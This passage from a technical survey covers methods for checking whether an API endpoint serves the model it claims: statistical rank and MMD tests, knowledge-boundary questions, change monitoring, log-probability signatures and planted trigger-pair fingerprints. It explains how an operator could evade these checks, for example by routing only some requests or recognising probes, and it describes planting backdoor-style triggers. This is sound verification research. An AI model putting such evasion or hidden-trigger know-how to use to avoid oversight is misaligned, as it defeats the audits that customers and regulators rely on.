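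The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the $m$ reference answers to the same prompt. If $b_i$ of the reference answers to prompt $i$ score lower than the endpoint's answer and $c_i$ score the same, its relative rank is

$$r_i = \frac{b_i + U_i c_i}{m}$$

The random number $U_i$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 93 of 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and two score the same, $r_i$ lies between 0.93 and 0.95. When the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of $r_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's model chooses unlikely tokens too often, the values of $r_i$ bunch near 1.

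To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the $n$ values and compare each with its place in a perfectly even spread. For the $k$-th smallest value, $v_k$, that place is $u_k = (k - 0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps, plus a small constant:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}(v_k - u_k)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large $\omega^2$ gives a small p-value. One test uses 100 prompts, so it needs 100 endpoint answers and 10,000 reference answers.

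Zhu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest operator might send only some requests to the substitute. They measured power at every share from none to all and reported the area under the resulting curve. A useless test scores about 0.05 on this scale, because it still raises false alarms 5% of the time. In the comparison below, MMD also had 100 endpoint answers to work with, ten to each of ten prompts:

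| Quantized version | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test and MMD both detect a large loss of precision but mostly miss a small one. The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit versions, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit Mistral or Gemma. The comparison may understate what MMD can do, since Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 250 answers.

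Both are also sensitive to changes that don't alter the weights. When Zhu and colleagues added hidden system prompts designed to stop a model from refusing requests, the rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895. A customer would probably want to know about such a prompt, but couldn't tell from an alarm whether the operator had changed the prompt or the model.

Trivial differences can trigger an alarm. One commercial host of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The MMD test, which compares characters position by position, flagged that endpoint every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it 21.1% of the time. Running the same models on a different Nvidia processor also raised the alarm rate, from the intended 5% to between 8% and 14% for the MMD test and between 6% and 9% for the rank test.

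### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

An auditor who mainly wants to catch a cheap model sold as an expensive one can use a test that ignores small changes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, uses questions about facts that are barely within the claimed model's knowledge or that it repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, to which GPT-5.4 consistently answers 126 °C. The test checks only whether the endpoint gives the same answer as the reference, so a consistent mistake is as useful as a correct answer.

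Fang and colleagues compared questions at three levels of difficulty on four models. On common facts, other models gave the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time, so those questions were poor at telling the models apart. On very obscure facts, the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts at the edge of its knowledge, it repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answer 44% to 79% of the time.

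To build a test, the auditor asks the reference model to propose numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. The auditor then asks about each fact repeatedly under different settings and keeps the questions whose answers always match. Each field has its own rule for a match, such as within 3 °C for a boiling point or the exact year for a software release. Finally, the auditor runs the questions again to measure how often the reference model's answers fail to match the stored ones.

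For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor kept 681 questions, and the model gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of them. Because that rate comes from a limited sample, KBF replaces it with the highest rate plausible at 99% confidence, about 6.4%. It then calculates how likely the endpoint's number of mismatches would be at that rate. If all 681 answers are usable, KBF flags the endpoint at about 55 mismatches, or 8%.

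Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models. KBF detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions, meaning those where the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. These included 12 within one model family. KBF raised no alarm in 16 tests of honest endpoints, or in 28 more in a second round in September 2026 with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. With no false alarms in 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

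The test works less well when the substitute is more capable than the claimed model, because a stronger model gets many of the same facts right. KBF missed 13 of 85 such upgrades, and in ten of those the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano. An operator trying to save money is unlikely to substitute a more expensive model, so these misses matter little to customers, but they matter to an inspector who suspects that an operator is hiding a more capable model.

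Fang and colleagues also changed the system prompt, temperature and added documents while leaving the model the same. In 30 such tests, KBF raised no false alarms, IRIS (a method discussed below) raised six, and Model Equality Testing raised 29. The KBF team ran these comparisons itself and had to adapt the competing methods. The high count for Model Equality Testing also depends partly on what counts as a false alarm, because the test was built to detect changes in the distribution of answers, and a new system prompt or temperature causes such changes.

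KBF's tolerance can cause it to miss quantization. When Fang and colleagues tested it on nine hosts serving quantized versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged none of them. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished three of the five GLM hosts and one of the four DeepSeek hosts from the reference. KBF therefore suits auditors looking for a different model, while the two-sample tests suit those who also care about numerical precision and can closely match the operator's settings.

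### How many queries a check needs

However clever the test, the difference between two models limits what an auditor can learn from a given number of answers. The total variation distance measures that difference for one prompt:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y|x) - Q(y|x)\right|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Let $e$ be the largest distance for any prompt the auditor might send, and let a test's advantage be its power minus its false-alarm rate. With $n$ independently sampled answers,

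$$\text{advantage} \leq n \times e$$

To see why, suppose that the claimed model and the substitute share their random draws as far as possible. Their answers to any one query then differ with probability at most $e$. Over $n$ queries, the chance of any difference is at most $ne$, and if every answer is the same, no test can tell the models apart. This bound also holds when the auditor chooses each query after reading the previous answers.

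If $e$ is 0.001, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate needs an advantage of 0.75, and therefore at least 750 queries. The actual number depends on how the models differ. If the substitute gives an answer 0.1% of the time that the claimed model never gives, an auditor needs about 1,600 queries to have an 80% chance of seeing it at least once. If instead the substitute says "yes" 50.1% of the time and the claimed model 50% of the time, the distance is the same, but the auditor needs about 1.5 million queries. Even that many might not show whether the model was substituted, because rounding noise on an honest server can also change the probability of a nearly tied token by more than 0.1 percentage points.

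### When only some requests go to a substitute

An operator can make detection harder by sending a random share $f$ of requests to the substitute and the rest to the claimed model. If $R$ is the substitute's distribution, the auditor sees

$$Q(y|x) = (1-f)\,P(y|x) + f\,R(y|x)$$

The difference from the reference copy is then only $f$ times as large. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a test that compares distributions needs roughly $1/f^2$ times as many samples, which means four times as many when $f$ is halved. Zhu and colleagues prove a result that implies this for the rank test.

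The cost grows much more slowly if some answers identify the substitute with certainty. The auditor then needs only one such answer. If every substitute answer gives itself away, the chance of catching at least one in $n$ queries is $1-(1-f)^n$. For a 5% share, 58 queries give a probability just under 95% and 59 give one just over it. The table compares this best case with a distribution test that needs 250 answers when every request goes to the substitute:

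| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Queries if every substitute answer is recognisable (95% probability) | Answers for a distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 6,250 |
| 10% | 29 | 25,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500,000 |

It is hard to recognize every answer that comes from a substitute model. If only half of them are recognizable, detecting a substitute that answers 5% of queries takes 119 queries instead of 59. False alarms are a bigger problem. To keep the total probability of a false alarm below 5% over 59 queries, the claimed model must give a suspicious answer less than about once in 1,180 queries. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,500 reference answers, none of them suspicious.

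*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which works between these two extremes. Like some of the naming methods, IRIS prompts the endpoint for random numbers, digits or coin flips. A classifier uses 179 features of each reply to estimate the probability that it came from the claimed model. A reply with an unusually low probability counts as a "tell". The claimed model also produces some tells, so IRIS raises an alarm only when there are more tells than expected by chance.

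The number of tells also gives an estimate of the share. Let $t$ be the fraction of the endpoint's replies that are tells, $a$ the fraction expected from the claimed model, and $q$ the fraction expected from the substitute:

$$\hat{f} = \frac{t - a}{q - a}$$

If 20 of 80 replies are tells, and the expected fractions are 5% for the claimed model and 55% for the substitute ($q$), the substitute's estimated share of replies is (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05), or 40%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can set $q$ to 1, which gives 21%, the smallest share consistent with the result.

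Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. When 30% of answers came from a substitute, IRIS detected it using 80 queries, with a mean power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When IRIS already had samples from the substitute, its estimate of the substitute's share was off by about 0.04. These figures cover only 218 of the 272 possible model pairs. The models in the other 54 gave replies that were too similar, often because they were closely related, so Zhang and colleagues left those pairs out. An operator who replaces a model with a smaller one from the same family might well create one of these harder pairs.

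They also measured how the number of queries needed grows as the share shrinks. For the typical pair they could separate, a score based on the replies distinguished honest from mixed traffic with an AUC of 0.95 after about 8 queries for a 40% share, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. The number doubles each time the share halves, much as it would with recognisable answers. The version of IRIS that produced the power of 0.85 scales less well, following the $1/f^2$ rule, because it allows for uncertainty in the claimed model's own rate of tells.

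That uncertainty may explain why Fang and colleagues got worse results from IRIS, which raised four false alarms in their basic test of 16 honest endpoints. They followed the rule in the published code, which assumes that an honest model produces tells 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had instead measured that rate on fresh reference answers. An auditor who uses IRIS should measure the rate again shortly before each audit.

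KBF can also detect when an operator sends only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations with eight pairs of models, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of detecting a budget substitute if it handled at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the minimum share was 22% to 55%. An operator who replaces 5% of requests would probably escape detection, but would save only a twentieth as much money as by replacing them all.

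All these calculations assume that the operator chooses at random which requests to send to a different model. An operator who recognises the auditor's probes can send all of them to the claimed model, and then the auditor's sample contains no substituted responses, even if other customers receive them.

### Where the reference copy comes from

For an open-weight model, the auditor can download and run the published weights. This is the strongest kind of reference because it doesn't depend on the operator. The rank test requires this local copy because the auditor has to see how the model ranks every token. The auditor still has to reproduce the operator's prompt template, sampling settings and number format, or the test may flag the differences in setup.

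Running a trusted copy of a large model is expensive. Gao and colleagues note that most users can't run the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and must rely on commercial hosts. For that model, they measured the distances between the hosts' outputs. An auditor can do the same and look for a host that differs from the rest, but most hosts could be using the same quantized version, and the outlier could be the only one serving the model at full precision.

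Outsiders cannot download a closed model, so Fang and colleagues use an official endpoint as the reference. This works for checking a reseller as long as the official service provides the model it claims to. Their reference for Claude Opus 4.6 ran on Amazon's cloud and was reached through OpenRouter, so the test depended on both companies passing on the real model.

An official endpoint can also change without notice. Fang and colleagues repeated their honest tests over several months using the original stored answers. All 16 models still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week, the mismatch rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers saw the same shift on the official service. They retested 11 models after 179 days and found that GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor relying on the old answers would have accused an honest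 GLM-5 reseller. Querying the official endpoint again on the day of the audit is safer, but it shows only that the reseller and the official service agree, not that either still serves the model the auditor first tested.

An auditor has no independent reference when the operator of a closed model is also its maker. If the auditor compares OpenAI's endpoint with itself, the answers will agree whether or not OpenAI is serving the model it claims. A government faces the same problem when it wants to know whether a rival's service runs the model its inspectors examined. If the inspectors could not take a copy, the best they can do with queries alone is record many answers during the inspection and compare later answers with those. A match would suggest that the model has not changed since then, but it would not show that the operator served the right model during the inspection.

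## Detecting silent changes and using token probabilities

An auditor who has no reference copy of the model but trusts the endpoint on the day of an inspection can record its answers that day and use them as the reference in later two-sample tests. Both sets of answers then come through the same service, so the prompt template and hardware affect the comparison only if the operator changes them after the inspection.

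### Repeating a fixed set of questions

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a program that questions an endpoint every few hours. Each round, which they call a fingerprint, consists of 800 requests for answers a few tokens long, with several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts. The program converts the answers to embeddings and compares the new round with the first one, using a measure called energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are the embeddings of two answers from the first round, and $Y$ and $Y'$ of two answers from the new one, the distance for one prompt is

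$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

The distance is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as answers from different rounds move further apart than answers from the same round. The program adds up the distances for all prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 24 independent tests of an unchanged endpoint have a 71% chance of raising at least one. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence over time using e-values, numbers that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. One standard way to convert a p-value to an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The auditor then multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If each test is valid regardless of earlier results, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 on an unchanged endpoint.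 A p-value of 0.04 becomes an e-value of 2.5, so three in a row give a product of about 16, and four give about 39, which exceeds 20 and would raise an alarm.

Leshin and colleagues don't specify their conversion or threshold. Their tests also share one baseline, so an unrepresentative first round would push all the later p-values in the same direction. After an alarm, the latest round becomes the new baseline.

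They tested the program on a server they controlled, making one change at a time. The program raised an alarm at the next round when they replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B, switched the serving software, or reduced the precision of Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits. It took 18 hourly rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The 8-bit result is better than Model Equality Testing's on similar copies. Stability Monitor uses more answers and compares the endpoint with its own past, which is a closer match than a separately run copy. However, the developers ran this validation themselves and report no detection rate over repeated trials. The program also raised an alarm for new serving software, so it can't separate a change of weights from a change in how the operator runs them.

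### Log-probability tracking

Counting sampled answers is an inefficient way to detect a small change in probability. If an update raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%, an auditor needs about 15,000 answers for an 80% chance of noticing. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities shows the shift directly, from −0.693 to −0.673, although rounding noise may obscure it.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this in a method they call LT. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. After repeating this several times in each period, the auditor averages the readings for each token. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the earlier average for token $i$, $\bar{b}_i$ the later one, and $n$ the number of tokens seen, the test statistic is

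$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

If three tokens' averages move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, $S$ is 0.2. A permutation test then gives the p-value. When a token is missing from the returned list, the method uses the lowest value on the list, since the token's actual value can't be higher.

Such a short prompt can work because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model and so affects answers to unrelated questions. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved the results by only about one percentage point.

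To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or setting some weights to zero. They compared LT with Model Equality Testing and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| LT | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
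| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt every hour, so collecting the ten new readings used in each test would take ten hours. The costs differ greatly, but the 95% confidence intervals for LT and the algebra questions overlap.

LT detected much smaller changes than the other two methods. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed about a thousandth of the weights. The algebra questions needed a sixteenth of the weights removed to reach that score, and Model Equality Testing needed half. LT also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model. In one small Qwen model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

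### Numerical variation and restricted access

An auditor can't detect a model change just by checking whether two log-probability readings differ, because rounding noise can also make them differ. The LT experiments included some of this noise by mixing the test prompts with other traffic, but a live service may also send successive requests to different kinds of processor.

When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints, they could not confirm which alarms were real, so they used a much stricter rule. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A shift of 1.0 in log-probability multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. This rule would probably miss a single step of fine-tuning, so the laboratory results overstate what LT can reliably detect in practice.

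Fu and colleagues suggest that token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary over many runs. An auditor could use this estimate to decide how much variation to tolerate on a particular probe.

Cai and colleagues judge log-probability methods more harshly in the September 2025 revision of their paper than in the first version, describing them as "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism in production environments". They were assessing whether an endpoint serves the claimed model, which an auditor would normally test against a copy running elsewhere, often on different hardware. LT compares an endpoint with its own earlier results, so hardware matters only if the operator changes it. LT is an inexpensive way to flag changes for further investigation, but it can't prove which model is running.

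Many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. In their 2025 survey, Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. These included all available xAI models, several OpenAI models and many open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned 5 log-probabilities per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20.

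Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, say instead that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider offering access to token probabilities. They may have meant a narrower kind of access, because their method needs values for thousands of tokens at each step.

Access can also change suddenly. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own service. That rule blocks one-token probes and makes each reading more expensive.

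### Questions on which the model is almost undecided

An auditor who sees only text can recover much of this sensitivity by choosing the right questions. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. If the gap between their scores is $g$, and no other token matters, the leading token has probability

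$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

The table shows what happens to this probability when a slight change in the weights widens the gap by 0.01:

| Temperature | Tokens tied before the change | Gap of 1 before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At low temperatures, a small change to the model is easy to detect if the most likely tokens were tied, and undetectable if one was clearly ahead. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to sampling noise grows without limit for almost any small change if at least two tokens are tied for first place, and falls to zero otherwise.

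Exact ties are common because computers store scores with few digits, though in theory they should almost never happen. Server noise then affects which tied token is chosen each time, so this test depends on variation that hampers other tests. If an operator made answers fully repeatable, this search would find no border inputs at temperature 0, but an auditor could then check whether the answers were still identical.

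The method, B3IT, has two stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Ask five of these another 50 times each to record their usual answers.
2. At each later check, ask the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

Suppose five prompts each have two equally likely answers, and each prompt is sent three times. An unchanged model gives the same answer to a prompt all three times about a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If the answers are independent, the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. A model that has shifted enough to settle on one answer to each prompt will do it every time. B3IT averages the total variation distance over the prompts and raises an alarm when the average is too high, so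 it can detect a change without complete agreement.

In tests on nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour, at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Auditors can't always find border inputs. Using 1,000 prompts, the researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The figure rose to 78% when they doubled the number of prompts and included models that had to reason first. They had excluded expensive endpoints, so the figures may not apply to the most advanced models. The search failed on two Amazon endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token. The method also relies on a low temperature, which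 auditors can't set on endpoints that reject temperature settings, such as Claude Opus 5's.

Border inputs are also specific to a model. A prompt that is a border input on one endpoint has 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint serving the same model, but hardly better than the usual odds on an endpoint serving a different model. After a real change, the auditor may therefore need to find new prompts, whereas Stability Monitor can keep its fixed set.

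### Signatures in the space of outputs

Log-probabilities can also reveal a mathematical property of the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $d$ is the model's hidden dimension, which is usually much smaller than its vocabulary size. Llama 3 8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so the scores of its 128,256 tokens can't vary independently.

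In a toy model with three tokens, a hidden dimension of two, and a matrix $W$ whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third score is always the sum of the first two. Every output therefore lies on one plane in three-dimensional space, so scores of 2, 1 and 5 can't have come from this model. In a real model, the outputs lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, whose position depends on $W$ and can identify the model. Log-probabilities preserve this pattern because each token's log-probability differs from its score by the same constant.

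To measure the space, a user collects outputs and checks whether each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Apart from rounding error, the number of independent outputs stops growing at the hidden dimension. Finlayson and colleagues list a confirmed hidden dimension of 1,536 for OpenAI's babbage-002 and an upper estimate of 4,650 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The method requires more than the top 20 log-probabilities, but some services let users add a bias to a token's score, which can raise any token into the visible list. The user can then calculate the token's original log-probability.

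Anyone who has measured the space can easily forge this linear signature by adjusting another model's scores to fit. Finlayson and colleagues propose a signature that is harder to copy. Almost all current models normalize the hidden state before the last step, which sets it to a fixed length. All possible hidden states therefore lie on a sphere, which the final layer stretches and rotates into a high-dimensional ellipse. A verifier checks an output by reversing the final layer and testing whether the result lies on the sphere.

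The researchers tested this on four open models after copying each target's linear signature onto the other models' outputs. They could still identify the true source because its outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse than the other models' outputs were. They could also use the ellipse to distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

A forger without the weights has to work out the ellipse's $d(d+3)/2$ unknown values from the model's outputs. Llama 3 8B would require about 8.4 million outputs. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4-turbo, it would cost more than $16 million.

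The forger then has to fit the ellipse, which takes about 64 times longer each time $d$ doubles. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that fitting one for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they extrapolated from dimensions of 256 or less and offer the figure only as a rough guide. The difficulty also grows far more slowly than it does for breaking a cryptographic code, and nobody has ruled out a faster method.

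Forgery resistance also requires that the weights be secret and that the endpoint return log-probabilities for at least $d$ tokens at each step. At 20 values per query, collecting these for one output from a model the size of Llama 3 8B would take at least 205 queries. The verifier also needs to know the ellipse, which is as hard for an outside auditor to find as for a forger. Finlayson and colleagues therefore imagine a law requiring providers to share it with a trusted third party. Someone could also assemble saved genuine outputs into a false answer, which a verifier could detect only with further checks, such as searching a database of everything the provider had generated.

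The ellipse check covers only the final layer, so an operator could fine-tune the earlier layers without changing the signature. It also protects only against forgers who lack the claimed model's weights. An operator who owns that model has them and can move a substitute model's scores onto the right ellipse before returning them.

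## Secret questions with known answers

Even when an endpoint returns only text, an auditor can identify a model with a trigger pair, which is a secret question and an answer that only that model should give. The unpublished bamboo-strip images served this purpose in the Llama3-V case.

A model's maker can plant trigger pairs by training the model on them, or someone who holds the weights can search an unmodified model for inputs that force a chosen answer. Xu and colleagues call planted pairs "invasive" and pairs found by search "intrinsic".

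### Planting pairs by training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on special inputs. Attackers plant backdoors to cause harm, but in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) planted them in image classifiers (programs that assign pictures to categories) to prove ownership. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, such as "automobile", and added two of the images to every batch of training data.

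The marked models gave the assigned label to all 100 images. Unmarked models did so for 7% of the images when there were 10 categories and for 1% when there were 100, about the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, going from 93.4% without the mark to 93.8% with it for 10 categories, and from 74.0% to 73.7% for 100. Neural networks have far more parameters than their task requires, so they can memorise a few exceptions with little effect on accuracy.

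*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to models that write text. The maker trains the model to answer a secret string of random tokens with a chosen word. The paper describes the method as harmless to the model, but Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, say the version that works through queries alone lowers the model's performance.

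Trigger questions made of random strings also stand out from ordinary ones. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) measured the perplexity of trigger questions for models that read both images and text. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. It averaged 76 for ordinary questions and 2,467 for those from Instructional Fingerprinting, so a hostile host could filter them out by perplexity.

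### Chain & Hash step by step

Chain & Hash, the method that Russinovich and colleagues propose, uses a hash function to choose the answers. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen number. The method has five steps:

1. Write ten questions. Each is either a string of ten random tokens or an unusual but sensible question, which the model itself can write.
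2. Choose the answers. The owner draws up a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", and uses the hash function to assign one to each question.
3. Train the model on the pairs until it gives every expected answer with a probability of at least 90%.
4. Keep the questions and the list of replies secret. The owner doesn't need to store the pairs, because the hash function will produce them again.
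5. Send the ten questions to the suspect endpoint. If at least two replies begin with the expected answer, the test counts as a match.

In the second step, let $q_i$ be one question, $Q$ the full set of questions and $R$ the list of replies. The owner joins them together ($\parallel$) and calculates

$$H_i = \text{SHA-256}(q_i \parallel Q \parallel R), \qquad j = H_i \bmod 256$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The number $j$, between 0 and 255, picks the reply. Because every hash includes all the questions, changing a word in one of them reassigns all ten answers.

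Most of the work in the third step is making the pairs reliable without affecting other answers. An operator's system prompt might tell the model to begin every reply with "ANSWER:", which would hide a match, so the owner trains each pair under many system prompts and with random tokens before and after the question. The training data also includes ordinary questions, some similar to the secret ones, and the training penalises the model for departing from its original answers to these.

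Russinovich and colleagues tested the method on four models from Meta and Microsoft. The average probability of the expected answers rose from almost zero to between 93.8% and 100%, and they report that scores on standard benchmarks did not fall much.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose that an unrelated model gives each expected answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least $m$ matches in $n$ questions is

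$$P(X \geq m) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With ten questions and $p$ = 1%, the model gives no matches 90.44% of the time, one match 9.14% of the time and two 0.415% of the time. It gives three or more 0.011% of the time, about once in 9,000 trials. The table shows how this chance changes with $p$ and the number of matches required. The last column shows how often the test would identify a marked model that still gives each answer 30% of the time, for example because later training has weakened the mark.

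| Matches required (of 10) | False match, $p$ = 10% | False match, $p$ = 1% | False match, $p$ = 0.1% | Detection of a weakened mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 1 in 234 | 1 in 22,000 | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 8 million | 62% |

Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave an expected answer less than 0.1% of the time, so they assume a 0.1% chance of an accidental match and require two matches. This makes the false-match rate 4.48 in 100,000. An owner who tests 1,000 unrelated endpoints would have about a 4% chance of at least one false match, which a second set of questions could expose.

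The calculation depends heavily on the matches being independent. Suppose one unrelated model in 100 has learned all ten answers from a leaked list in its training data, and the rest know none. Each answer still has a 1% chance of matching on a randomly chosen model, but the chance of three or more matches is now one in 100 instead of one in 9,000. Choosing the answers at random protects against coincidences caused by habits that many models share, but not against leaks.

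### Planting thousands of pairs

An owner may need far more than ten pairs, because each public check can use some up. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, report that earlier methods planted at most about 100 pairs. With natural English questions and random answers, the model's performance fell substantially beyond 256 pairs. A random answer is so improbable after a normal sentence that training has to change the model a great deal to produce it.

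Their solution is to choose answers that are unusual but still sensible. The trigger question is the first 16 tokens of an ordinary sentence. The method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, and picks at random from the next three. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and so on, it sets aside the first three tokens and picks one of the following three. In one example, the sentence says that proteins "play a vital role", and the planted continuation begins with "as enzymes". Nasery and colleagues call this Perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus.

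Two precautions limit the damage to the model. After each training step, the updated weights are averaged with the original model's weights, which count for 75% of the average. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text generated by the original model.

With this method, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 question-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and report no significant loss across six benchmarks. With 1,024 pairs, the average benchmark score was 61.1, compared with 55.8 for random answers planted with the same precautions. Performance fell by about 5% on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and on models from the Mistral and Gemma families, which a commercial developer might not accept.

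A sensible answer is also easier to give by accident. Since the method picks each answer at random from three tokens, an unrelated model could match at most a third of the answers on average, even if it always chose one of the three. If the test requires $m$ matches in $M$ questions and the method picks from $k$ tokens, the false-match rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

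With $k$ = 3, requiring 60 matches in 100 questions limits the false-positive rate to about one in 1.5 million. This bound holds however the unrelated model tends to answer, as long as it has had no access to the pairs. Real models are far below the limit. For most of the unmarked models tested, the planted answers usually had a probability below 10%, and ten questions were enough to separate marked from unmarked models fairly well.

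System prompts were a bigger problem than false matches. A model trained on 1,024 question-answer pairs gave the expected answer 99.2% of the time without a system prompt, but only 55.1% of the time with one. Including system prompts in the training raised that 55.1% to 98.5%.

With a large supply of pairs, an owner can also trace which customer leaked a model by giving each customer a copy with a different random selection of pairs. If there are 2,048 pairs and each has a 24.3% chance of being included, a copy contains about 498. When the owner questions a leaked copy, about 498 answers match that customer's selection, and only about 121 match any other customer's. Several customers could compare their copies and suppress answers that differ, but some pairs would be present in all of them. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, the method almost always identified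 at least one of the three when there were more than 2,048 pairs.

### Finding pairs in an unmodified model

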